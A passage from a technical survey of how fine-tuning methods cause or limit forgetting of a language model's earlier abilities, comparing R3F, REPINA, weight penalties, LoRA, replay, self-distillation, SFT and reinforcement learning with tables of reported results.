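Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being favourable, and 0.80 after the noise is added. The two divergences are 0.037 and 0.044, so with $\lambda = 1$ the loss rises by 0.081. The real noise has a scale of only 0.00001 and would change the prediction far less. With so many dimensions, a random direction is rarely close to the one that changes the prediction most, so R3F measures typical sensitivity, while SMART searches for the worst case.

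R4F adds a limit on the output layer through spectral normalisation. This divides each of the layer's weight matrices by its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The normalised matrices cannot magnify a difference between two representations. This is meant to make the penalty on predictions constrain the underlying representations more tightly. R4F does not apply to text generation, where the matrix that scores the vocabulary already belongs to the pre-trained network. There $g$ is only the softmax, which has no weights to normalise.

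Stable predictions do not guarantee preserved representations, even in classifiers. Aghajanyan and colleagues' derivation uses the determinant of the output matrix, so the matrix must be square. A classifier that turns a long vector into two scores has a non-square matrix, and it can make the same prediction from very different representations. In the toy model, a sentiment classifier that uses only the first entry would make the same predictions if the second entry lost its information about tense, so the R3F penalty would not rise.

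### Cost and results

R3F's clear advantage is speed. The table counts a backward pass as two forward passes.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| R3F and R4F | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| SMART and FreeLB, one search step | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| SMART and FreeLB, three search steps | 4 | 4 | 12 |

On GLUE, R3F roughly matched the adversarial methods. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, Aghajanyan and colleagues report 71.2 for R3F, 71.1 for FreeLB, 70.6 for SMART and 68.0 for standard fine-tuning. But the R3F score is the best of ten runs, while the FreeLB score, from Zhu and colleagues, is the median of five. The highest median on CoLA in the R3F paper is 70.6.

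The summarisation results are more relevant to sequence models. Aghajanyan and colleagues added the R3F term to the usual loss for BART.

| Dataset | ROUGE-1, standard | ROUGE-1, R3F | ROUGE-2, standard | ROUGE-2, R3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 44.16 | 44.38 | 21.28 | 21.53 |
| Gigaword (headlines) | 39.29 | 40.45 | 20.09 | 20.69 |
| Reddit TIFU (personal stories) | 24.19 | 30.31 | 8.12 | 10.98 |

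ROUGE-1 counts shared single words. The gain on Reddit TIFU is large, but the gain on CNN/DailyMail could easily be noise, since the table doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

Aghajanyan and colleagues expected the method to help most with cross-lingual transfer, where a model fine-tuned in one language must retain what it learned about others in pre-training. They tested this on XNLI, in which a multilingual model is fine-tuned on English examples to judge whether one text implies another, then tested in 15 languages. The average score rose from 80.9% to 81.2% with R3F and 81.4% with R4F. With R4F, however, English improved by 0.5 points, and the other 14 languages improved by the same amount on average, although Swahili fell by 1.2 points. If the method mainly protected what the model had learned about other languages, those languages should have gained more than English.

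All these scores measure performance on the fine-tuning task, so a gain may simply reflect less overfitting. The baselines are also the standard methods of 2020, and the models tested have fewer than a billion parameters.

### Penalties on representations and weights

Razdaibiedina and colleagues repeated the transfer probes with a BERT model, fine-tuning it on one of eight tasks and probing it on 12 others. They found that R3F did slightly worse than standard fine-tuning. They also measured how widely the representations spread, using the geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues of the matrix of their inner products.

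| Fine-tuning method | Average probe score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.4 | 92 |
| R3F | 38.5 | 93 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 43.2 | 118 |
| Top layers restarted from random values | 44.0 | 90 |
| REPINA, direct | 48.1 | 134 |
| REPINA, with a small network | 47.1 | 91 |

This shows that R3F's benefit for representations depends on the setting. It isn't an exact replication, since Aghajanyan and colleagues used RoBERTa and often much larger training sets.

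REPINA, Razdaibiedina and colleagues' own method, turns their reconstruction test into a penalty. It adds to the task loss

$$\lambda \min_{\phi \in \Phi} \sum_x \left\| f_{\text{pre}}(x) - \phi(f_{\text{fin}}(x)) \right\|^2$$

where $f_{\text{pre}}$ and $f_{\text{fin}}$ are the representations before and after fine-tuning. The set $\Phi$ determines how flexible the reconstructing function $\phi$ can be. In the direct version, $\phi$ leaves its input unchanged, so the penalty is the plain squared distance. The other version uses a two-layer network.

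The three example vectors of the toy model show why $\Phi$ matters. The direct penalty is 600 for adding 10 to every entry, which loses no information, but only 0.77 for setting the second entry to zero. If $\phi$ may be any linear function plus a constant, the penalty is zero for the shift but still 0.54 for the erasure.

This flexibility did not improve the average probe score, which was one point higher for the direct version. The two versions also acted on different layers, and the choice of layer may matter as much as the flexibility. The direct version worked better on an intermediate layer than on the top one, and restarting the top layers gave better probe scores than standard fine-tuning. The last column supports the earlier distinction between crowding and lost information. REPINA with a small network left the vectors no more spread out than standard fine-tuning did, yet its probe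 score was 7.7 points higher.

A simpler method penalizes changes to the weights by adding $\lambda \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{pre}})^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_i^{\text{pre}}$ is the pre-trained value of weight $i$. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) multiplies each term by an estimate of how important that weight was for earlier tasks. Neither penalty requires a second run through the pre-trained model, but both can give the same penalty to a weight change that scrambles the representations and one that hardly affects them.

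### Training the output layer first

Linear probing followed by fine-tuning trains the output layer before the features start to change, which removes a cause of damage to the features instead of penalising the damage. In Kumar and colleagues' linear model, the method gives zero error on shifted data throughout training if the pre-trained features are perfect. They could not prove a similar bound for imperfect features. The method did well in their image tests, except on satellite pictures from the same region as the training data. Its accuracy there was 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the pre-trained features suited such pictures poorly and had to change. The method needs about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, since training only the last layer adds little.

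*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) reports the same pattern in transformer language models. Features changed less with linear probing followed by fine-tuning than with standard fine-tuning, and results were better on both familiar and shifted data. The output layer's weights also grew much larger during linear probing, so a smaller change in the features was enough to change a prediction. R4F instead holds the size of these weights fixed, so the two methods use the output layer differently to protect the features.

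The method has little to offer when a language model keeps its pre-trained output layer.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA freezes every pre-trained matrix $W$ and adds a learned product $BA$ to it, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that share a small dimension $r$, the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing $BA$ restores the pre-trained model exactly, but the representations can still change a great deal while $BA$ is in place.

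*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on tests of earlier abilities. After instruction tuning on code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.414 and the LoRA model 0.509. After tuning on mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 and 0.567. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both models fitted the new task equally well, which suggests that learning less does not fully explain the difference. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more.

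Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 205 million parameters on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more, contrary to the usual result. The comparison may be unfair to LoRA, because they used one small learning rate for every method and LoRA usually works best with a larger one. Still, training few weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty on the adapter, weighted by how sensitive the model's earlier abilities are to each change. This preserved about 4 percentage points more of the original performance than plain LoRA.

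### Replaying pre-training data

Replay mixes pre-training text into the fine-tuning data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) points out that this amounts to adding the pre-training loss to the fine-tuning loss as a regulariser:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

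This term directly rewards the model for still predicting the pre-training text well, which a penalty on weights does not do. Fine-tuning can no longer freely change the features that help predict that text, which removes part of the cause of representational collapse.

Replaying pre-training data during fine-tuning can even help with the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on web text and then on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing web text into the second stage lowered the loss on the target data. Reaching the same loss without replay would have required up to 1.87 times as much target data. This figure was lowest for code, at 1.09 times, and the benefit shrank when pre-training had already included some of the target data. In Llama models with 8 billion parameters,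 replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%.

The price is longer training. If half the updates use old text, fine-tuning takes twice as many updates to cover the new data.

Developers of open models seldom publish their pre-training data, so anyone who fine-tunes such a model needs substitute text to replay. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and replayed text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3. Ordinary next-token training on this text made the model forget more than it did without replay. A KL penalty that kept the model's predictions on the same text close to its original ones almost eliminated forgetting. They suggest this is likely because the ordinary loss teaches the model another new distribution, whereas the KL penalty only discourages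 change. Text generated by the Llama model itself worked equally well with the KL penalty.

Replay cannot help a model that has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text, using either 20 or 17,000 tokens per parameter. The model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could then improve its Spanish without losing English. The one trained on 17,000 was close to the limit of what it could store, so improving its Spanish always made its English worse, however they set the penalty. Low learning rates also reduced forgetting, but cutting the rate to a tenth took about ten times as many updates. With replay, a high learning rate did little harm.

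### New facts that displace old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested several of these methods on the same problem. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered that question correctly before fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts that it could already recall and 8,000 that it could not. A typical fact was which country a place is in. They then tested the model on other facts that it could recall before training.

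Accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the model only on facts it could already recall, accuracy stayed at 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

| Method | Held-out facts still correct | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
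| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on weight changes | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |

Self-distillation penalizes changes in the model's predictions. Kaplan and colleagues freeze a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then add a penalty to the loss equal to the KL divergence from the copy's next-token distribution to the current model's at every position in the training text. Unlike on-policy methods, this does not require the model to generate text. Training only the attention layers also protects the old facts, but does so by preventing the model from learning new ones, which is acceptable if the developer only wants to teach a format.

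When the weight penalty was set high, EWC kept 86.9% of the held-out facts, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

To find out why models forget old facts, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. After a million new facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the invented names resembled real ones, but by only about 4 points when they were random identifiers. A lack of storage space should have caused similar damage in both cases.

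They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens with random ones. The table gives the average cosine similarity to real cities in the last layer before fine-tuning, and the forgetting after 10,000 new facts.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
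| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Let $k$ be the representation of a place and $u_y$ the output vector for country $y$. Learning that a new place lies in country $a$ changes the score of $y$ for an old place by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

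where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ the average output vector under the model's current prediction. Suppose an update raises the score of Greece by 2 for Bergadena. If Milan's representation overlaps with Bergadena's by 0.71, the score of Greece for Milan rises by 1.42. That is enough to overtake Italy if Italy led by 1. With an overlap of 0.45, the rise is 0.90 and Milan stays in Italy.

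This also suggests why a weight penalty helps so little. The size of the weight change depends on the new fact, not on which old facts have similar representations, so the penalty restrains a harmless update as much as a harmful one. However, the model of memory is only a rough guide because it assumes the representations stay fixed during fine-tuning.

The representations of held-out places did move during training. Kaplan and colleagues measured this drift in a middle layer, as one minus the cosine similarity between a place's representation before and after training. In the test with 10,000 name-like places, drift reached about 11% with standard fine-tuning and levelled off near 5% with self-distillation. With random identifiers, drift also stopped near 5%, so drift of that size seems to come from learning the question format. A weight penalty left forgetting near 10 points, about the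 same as standard fine-tuning, while self-distillation reduced it to about 3.

On ordinary instruction data the problem was much smaller. Standard fine-tuning on 15,000 examples left accuracy on known facts 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points, or six questions out of 229, below the original model's. With self-distillation, the drop from the peak was 1.7 points and the answers were rated about as good.

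### Weights, representations or outputs

These results favour constraining outputs when a language model has to learn new facts. R3F also constrains outputs, but it did not protect BERT's representations in Razdaibiedina and colleagues' probes. This may be because R3F compares the model with itself under noise, rather than with a frozen copy as self-distillation does, so nothing in its loss ties the model to an earlier state. The size of the output may also matter, since a classifier produces only a handful of probabilities, while a language model's output covers a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000 tokens and depends on far more of the representation.

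Constraining only the 76 tokens with the highest probability under the frozen copy at each position gave Kaplan and colleagues the same benefit as constraining the whole vocabulary. Constraining 76 random tokens did nothing. The benefit seems to come from constraining the plausible alternatives, such as the other countries that Milan might be in.

Weight penalties have worked better elsewhere. They raised BERT's probe scores, and they delayed or prevented the decay of representations in Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments. Fine-tuning in those experiments only removed options and taught the model no new associations, so the penalty didn't have to be balanced against new learning.

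The case for constraining representations directly is harder to judge. REPINA had the best probe scores, but Razdaibiedina and colleagues tested it on classifiers, and Kaplan and colleagues did not include a representation penalty in their comparison. They also measured drift only as a distance, so the forgotten facts may still be present in the hidden states.

A penalty on outputs also protects only the knowledge used in the texts it is applied to. Kaplan and colleagues could apply it to the fine-tuning data because their held-out questions had the same form and concerned similar places. Marek and colleagues needed general text because Verilog examples use little of the scientific and everyday knowledge they wanted the model to keep.

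## What training on its own output does to a model's earlier abilities

The penalties in the previous section limit how far training can change a model. Most remedies for exposure bias train the model on its own output, which can damage or protect its earlier abilities, depending largely on the training targets paired with that output.

### A translation model that got worse on correct prefixes

In *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, Korakakis and Vlachos treated scheduled sampling as a kind of fine-tuning. They trained translation models by maximum likelihood, continued with scheduled sampling, and tested whether the second stage damaged what the models had learned in the first. Each model translated the test sentences twice, once from its own prefixes and once with the gold prefix at every position. The table gives BLEU for transformers,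 including a version trained with the EWC penalty on weight changes.

| Languages | Training | Own prefixes | Gold prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | Likelihood | 34.08 | 35.96 |
| German–English | Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 |
| German–English | Scheduled sampling with EWC | 35.19 | 33.17 |
| Vietnamese–English | Likelihood | 27.13 | 29.14 |
| Vietnamese–English | Scheduled sampling | 27.57 | 22.42 |
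| Vietnamese–English | Scheduled sampling with EWC | 28.16 | 26.05 |

Gold prefixes raised the likelihood-trained models' scores by about 2 points, but lowered scores by about 5 points after scheduled sampling. Recurrent models showed the same pattern. However, a model may perform better after a correct prefix in its own wording than after a gold prefix.

Korakakis and Vlachos also used Voita and colleagues' method to measure how much the transformers relied on the source sentence. As the prefix grew, the source's share of influence fell less after scheduled sampling than after likelihood training. This partly supports Huszár's argument that scheduled sampling teaches models to ignore the prefix. Korakakis and Vlachos see the greater reliance on the source as an advantage in translation, because the model's own prefix may contain errors while the source is always correct.

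To protect performance on gold prefixes, they added the EWC penalty to the scheduled-sampling loss:

$$L_{\text{EWC}} = L_{\text{SS}} + \lambda \sum_j F_j\,\big(\theta_j - \theta_j^{\text{gold}}\big)^2$$

Here $\theta_j^{\text{gold}}$ is the value of weight $j$ after likelihood training. The importance $F_j$, known as the Fisher information, is roughly the average squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight, computed on gold prefixes. If two weights both move by 0.1 and have importances of 50 and 0.5, the first adds $0.5\lambda$ to the loss and the second adds $0.005\lambda$. Training can therefore adapt to the model's own prefixes mainly by changing weights that matter little for gold ones.

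The next table gives transformer results with the model's own prefixes on all four datasets. The sentence-level oracle is Zhang and colleagues' version of scheduled sampling.

| Training | German–English | Vietnamese–English | English–German | English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 34.08 | 27.13 | 27.26 | 38.92 |
| Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 27.57 | 27.92 | 39.86 |
| Scheduled sampling with EWC | 35.19 | 28.16 | 28.44 | 40.33 |
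| Sentence-level oracle | 34.89 | 27.82 | 28.34 | 40.51 |
| Sentence-level oracle with EWC | 35.24 | 28.11 | 28.61 | 40.83 |

Adding EWC to scheduled sampling raised scores by about half a point on every dataset. On gold prefixes, EWC recovered between half and two-thirds of what scheduled sampling had lost.

These models had no general pre-training, so the experiment shows damage to a skill learned from likelihood training, not to pre-trained features. The damage may also come from the targets rather than the model's own tokens, since scheduled sampling often trains the model on a target that doesn't fit a prefix mixing reference tokens with its own. In reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, the feedback applies to what the model wrote, and the results are very different.

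### Two ways to solve the same task

Many tasks, such as replying with an even digit, have several right answers, so two models can do equally well on them after changing by very different amounts.

| | "4" | "8" | "3" (wrong) | KL from start to new | KL from new to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 | | |
| Policy A | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.010 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Policy B | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 3.20 | 2.16 |

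Both new policies are right 99% of the time. Policy A keeps the original 4:1 ratio between the right answers, while policy B reverses the model's preference and ends up much further from the original model.

Reinforcement learning moves the model towards policy A. The model samples answers from its current distribution, and the reward selects the correct ones. Fitting the model exactly to the selected answers multiplies the probabilities of "4" and "8" by the same factor. SFT fits the model to its labels, so if every reference answer is "8", the model ends at policy B.

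*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that this reweighted distribution has the smallest KL divergence to the current model among all distributions that give only right answers. Under further assumptions, repeating the process leads to the perfect policy closest to the starting model. Neural networks do not generally meet these assumptions, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

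### Forgetting and KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of outputs for each prompt and scores each one relative to the others. For GRPO, they used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept nearly all their earlier performance, while those trained with SFT lost much more. A robot-control model showed the same pattern.

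To look for the cause, they needed more runs than were practical with large models, so they trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. For the digits, only parity mattered, so any even label counted as correct for an even digit. In the first stage, they gave each digit a random label of the correct parity. For SFT, they chose labels arbitrarily from a narrower range, and in one version they labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. They measured forgetting by the network's accuracy on clothing.

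Across about 500 checkpoints per method, the KL divergence from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The same curve fitted both SFT and reinforcement learning. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% of the variation, and the size of changes in hidden activations explained 52% to 55%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

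They then used SFT to train a model on the best possible labels, drawn from whichever distribution of correct answers was closest to the starting model's. In the even-digit example, these labels would be "4" 80% of the time and "8" 20%. The model trained on these labels forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's results. Both tests suggest that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm.

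### On-policy data, negative feedback and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in its data, but it can also lower the probability of wrong answers, and it often includes a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues used four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effect of the data from the effect of lowering the probability of wrong answers.

| Source of the answers | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
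|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Fixed external data | SFT: much forgetting | SimPO: much forgetting |

1–0 REINFORCE amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled as the model changes. SimPO trains the model to prefer a fixed right answer to a fixed wrong one. How much the model forgot depended on where the answers came from, not on whether training used negative feedback.

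In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with other tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic game called Countdown. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the SFT answers. Each cell below gives the gain on the new task, then the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points.

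| Model | Method | Instructions | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama, 8B | REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama, 8B | GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen, 7B | SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen, 7B | REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen, 7B | GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

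REINFORCE often learned less, which may partly explain why it forgot so little. That explanation fits GRPO's results on Countdown less well, because GRPO gained far more than SFT without losing earlier abilities. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

Chen and colleagues also varied how recent the model's own answers were. SFT on correct answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data led to little or no forgetting. Sampling once per pass takes much less compute than sampling at every update.

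The KL account does not easily explain the failure with the starting model's answers. Correct samples from the starting model come from exactly the reweighted distribution in Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, so fitting that distribution should have caused little forgetting. Instead, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, and its KL divergence was nearly ten times that of GRPO. The model may have fitted the particular sampled answers too closely instead of learning their distribution. Forgetting would then depend on the strength of the updates as well as the source of the data.

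### Why the direction of the divergence can mislead

Reverse KL usually drops parts of a distribution, yet a method related to it protects old abilities. Chen and colleagues examined this with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the model was a single curve, it had to move away from the old knowledge to reach the new task. At the same level of learning, forward KL lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old curve, and reverse KL lost 0.70.

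The result changed when the model had two curves. Reverse KL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first almost intact, while forward KL also took probability from the first and lost 0.12 of the overlap. The two-curve case seems closer to large language models, which have many kinds of behaviour. But when the new task lay further from the model's second curve, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too.

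*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a related result for a model with an old part and a new part. If a share $\lambda$ of the SFT data is old, the best solution gives the old part a weight of $\lambda$, which is zero when all the data is new. The reverse KL objective in this analysis has a target that already includes the old behaviour, so part of its advantage comes from the target rather than the direction of the divergence.

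### Whether distance from the starting model is enough

Later experiments generally support a link between KL divergence and forgetting. *GFT* (2026) reports that SFT on mathematics produced the largest KL divergence and the most forgetting, while GRPO kept the model close to its starting point. *TMS* (2026) also finds that methods with a larger divergence tend to cause more forgetting.

But the link is not always close. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on two smaller models, the correlation was only 0.52. SFT on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's own initial answers to MMLU questions gave a KL divergence of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points. SFT on the external answers gave a larger divergence (9.2) but a smaller drop (11.9 points).

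*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compares two models whose outputs had moved almost equally far, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy. The SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance, and the model trained by on-policy distillation kept 95%. The experiment was small and did not use KL divergence, but it suggests that models can move equally far and keep different amounts of their earlier performance.

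Some external data also do less harm than others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes SFT of a Gemma model and a Qwen model on solutions from another Qwen model. The Gemma model forgot much more, presumably because the solutions were less like the Gemma model's own. The Qwen model trained by SFT even beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test outside the training data.

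*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces most of the forgetting to positions where the model is confident in one token but the reference has another. Leaving these positions out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting, even though the data were still off-policy. The reference token need not be better than the model's choice. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple theoretical model that correct demonstrations can cause forgetting if training also fits their style.

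### Self-distillation from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but many tasks come only with example answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples for on-policy training, in a method called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The same model is both student and teacher. The student generates an answer from a prompt that contains only the question, and is trained to match the teacher's next-token distributions on that answer. The teacher's prompt also contains an example answer. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation only to limit changes in the model's predictions on fixed text.

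The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher improves during training. The method works only if the example makes the teacher more accurate without changing its behaviour too much. On tool use, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of problems without examples and 100% with them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

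When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on tool use, chemistry and medical questions in succession, SDFT added each skill while keeping the others, whereas SFT lost earlier skills as soon as training moved on. To check whether the better teacher alone explained the gains, they also trained students on fixed outputs from the same teacher. Those students did better than SFT on tool use but worse than SDFT.

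SDFT also helped when the training examples lacked reasoning. SFT on short medical answers lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its outputs by 29%. SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened outputs by only 9%.

SDFT requires a model that can learn from an example in its prompt. In chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat SFT by 4 points with 7 billion parameters and by 7 points with 14 billion. It took about four times as long as SFT. Student models also sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, although they had no text to refer to.

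### SFT with gentler settings

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026), Joshi, Srebro and Malach challenged the claim that on-policy data are necessary. They reran experiments from *Retaining by Doing* with a learning rate one fifth or one tenth of the original and with smaller batches, which allow more updates in the same number of passes through the data. Each cell gives the change on the new task, then the average change on earlier ones.

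| Llama model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared, and GRPO kept a clear advantage only with the smaller model. The original settings came from the released training script, which used a learning rate ten times the rate Chen and colleagues' paper gives for the 8B models.

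Joshi and colleagues then compared SFT with SDFT on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They chose each method's settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change in nine earlier abilities.

| New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | SDFT gain | SDFT drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam, where it gained 18.5 points and SFT only 7.3 when forgetting was limited to at most 3 points. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates. Choosing settings by the new-task score alone, as Shenfeld and colleagues had done for SDFT and its rivals, gave SFT another 2.2 points on chemistry but lowered its performance on earlier abilities by 7.1 points.

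The criticism applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from a sweep of learning rates and batch sizes. The criticism is also consistent with the KL account, because a low learning rate may be another way to keep the model close to its starting point. These results do contradict the stronger claim that SFT must cause forgetting because its data are off-policy.

Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the damage appeared when the model had to write an answer. At the highest learning rate, scores on tasks such as coding and following instructions fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 on tests with fixed answer options. The model may have kept the knowledge but lost the ability to express it, which would fit Luo and colleagues' finding that behaviour can change before representations do. Exposure bias could also account for some of the difference, because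 writing an answer requires a model to continue its own text, but task scores alone can't separate these causes.

### Losing alternative answers

A model can keep its average score and still lose some of what it could do before. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) cites a test in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average score (pass@1) from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered its pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%.

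Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, explain how this can happen. In their setting, the teacher's example is one of the student's own correct answers. Common answers are more likely to become examples, and each example leads the teacher to favour similar answers. Suppose one right answer starts out $k$ times as likely as another. In the ideal solution, the ratio becomes

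$$k \exp\left(\frac{i_1 - i_2}{1+\beta}\right)$$

where $i_1$ and $i_2$ are the average changes in the two answers' log-probabilities when the teacher sees an example, and $\beta$ is the strength of a KL penalty towards the starting model. In the even-digit example, $k = 4$. If $i_1 - i_2 = 1$ and there is no penalty, the ratio grows to about 11. Ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and equal rewards would leave it at 4.

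One study trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs that had both easy and hard routes to the goal. The self-distilled model scored well on a single attempt (pass@1), but further attempts added little. It solved none of the test graphs that required a varied set of routes, and its answers covered fewer kinds of route than those of the model trained with GRPO. On science questions, self-distillation also had higher pass@1 than GRPO but gained less from extra attempts.

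Shenfeld and colleagues found no such loss with SDFT, which kept its advantage over both SFT and the original model up to 128 attempts. They used expert examples and did not include GRPO in that comparison, so both results can be true. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee variety, because a rare answer contributes little to the divergence even if the model almost stops giving it.

### Measurements of the representations

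Most of this evidence consists of task scores, but Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) also compared representations. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on random Wikipedia paragraphs, which were unrelated to the new task. Their measure, CKNNA, compares how similar the paragraphs are to one another in each model, giving the most weight to close neighbours. A score near 1 means the two models arrange the paragraphs in almost the same way.

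The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although both did about equally well on the new task. Shifting or rotating all the vectors together does not change this score, unlike a measure of how far they moved. But the score does not test for lost information as a probe would, so 0.56 shows a large change but not necessarily representational collapse. Probes would show whether information was lost, and repeating the comparison with SFT at a learning rate chosen for retention would show whether off-policy data or aggressive training caused the change.
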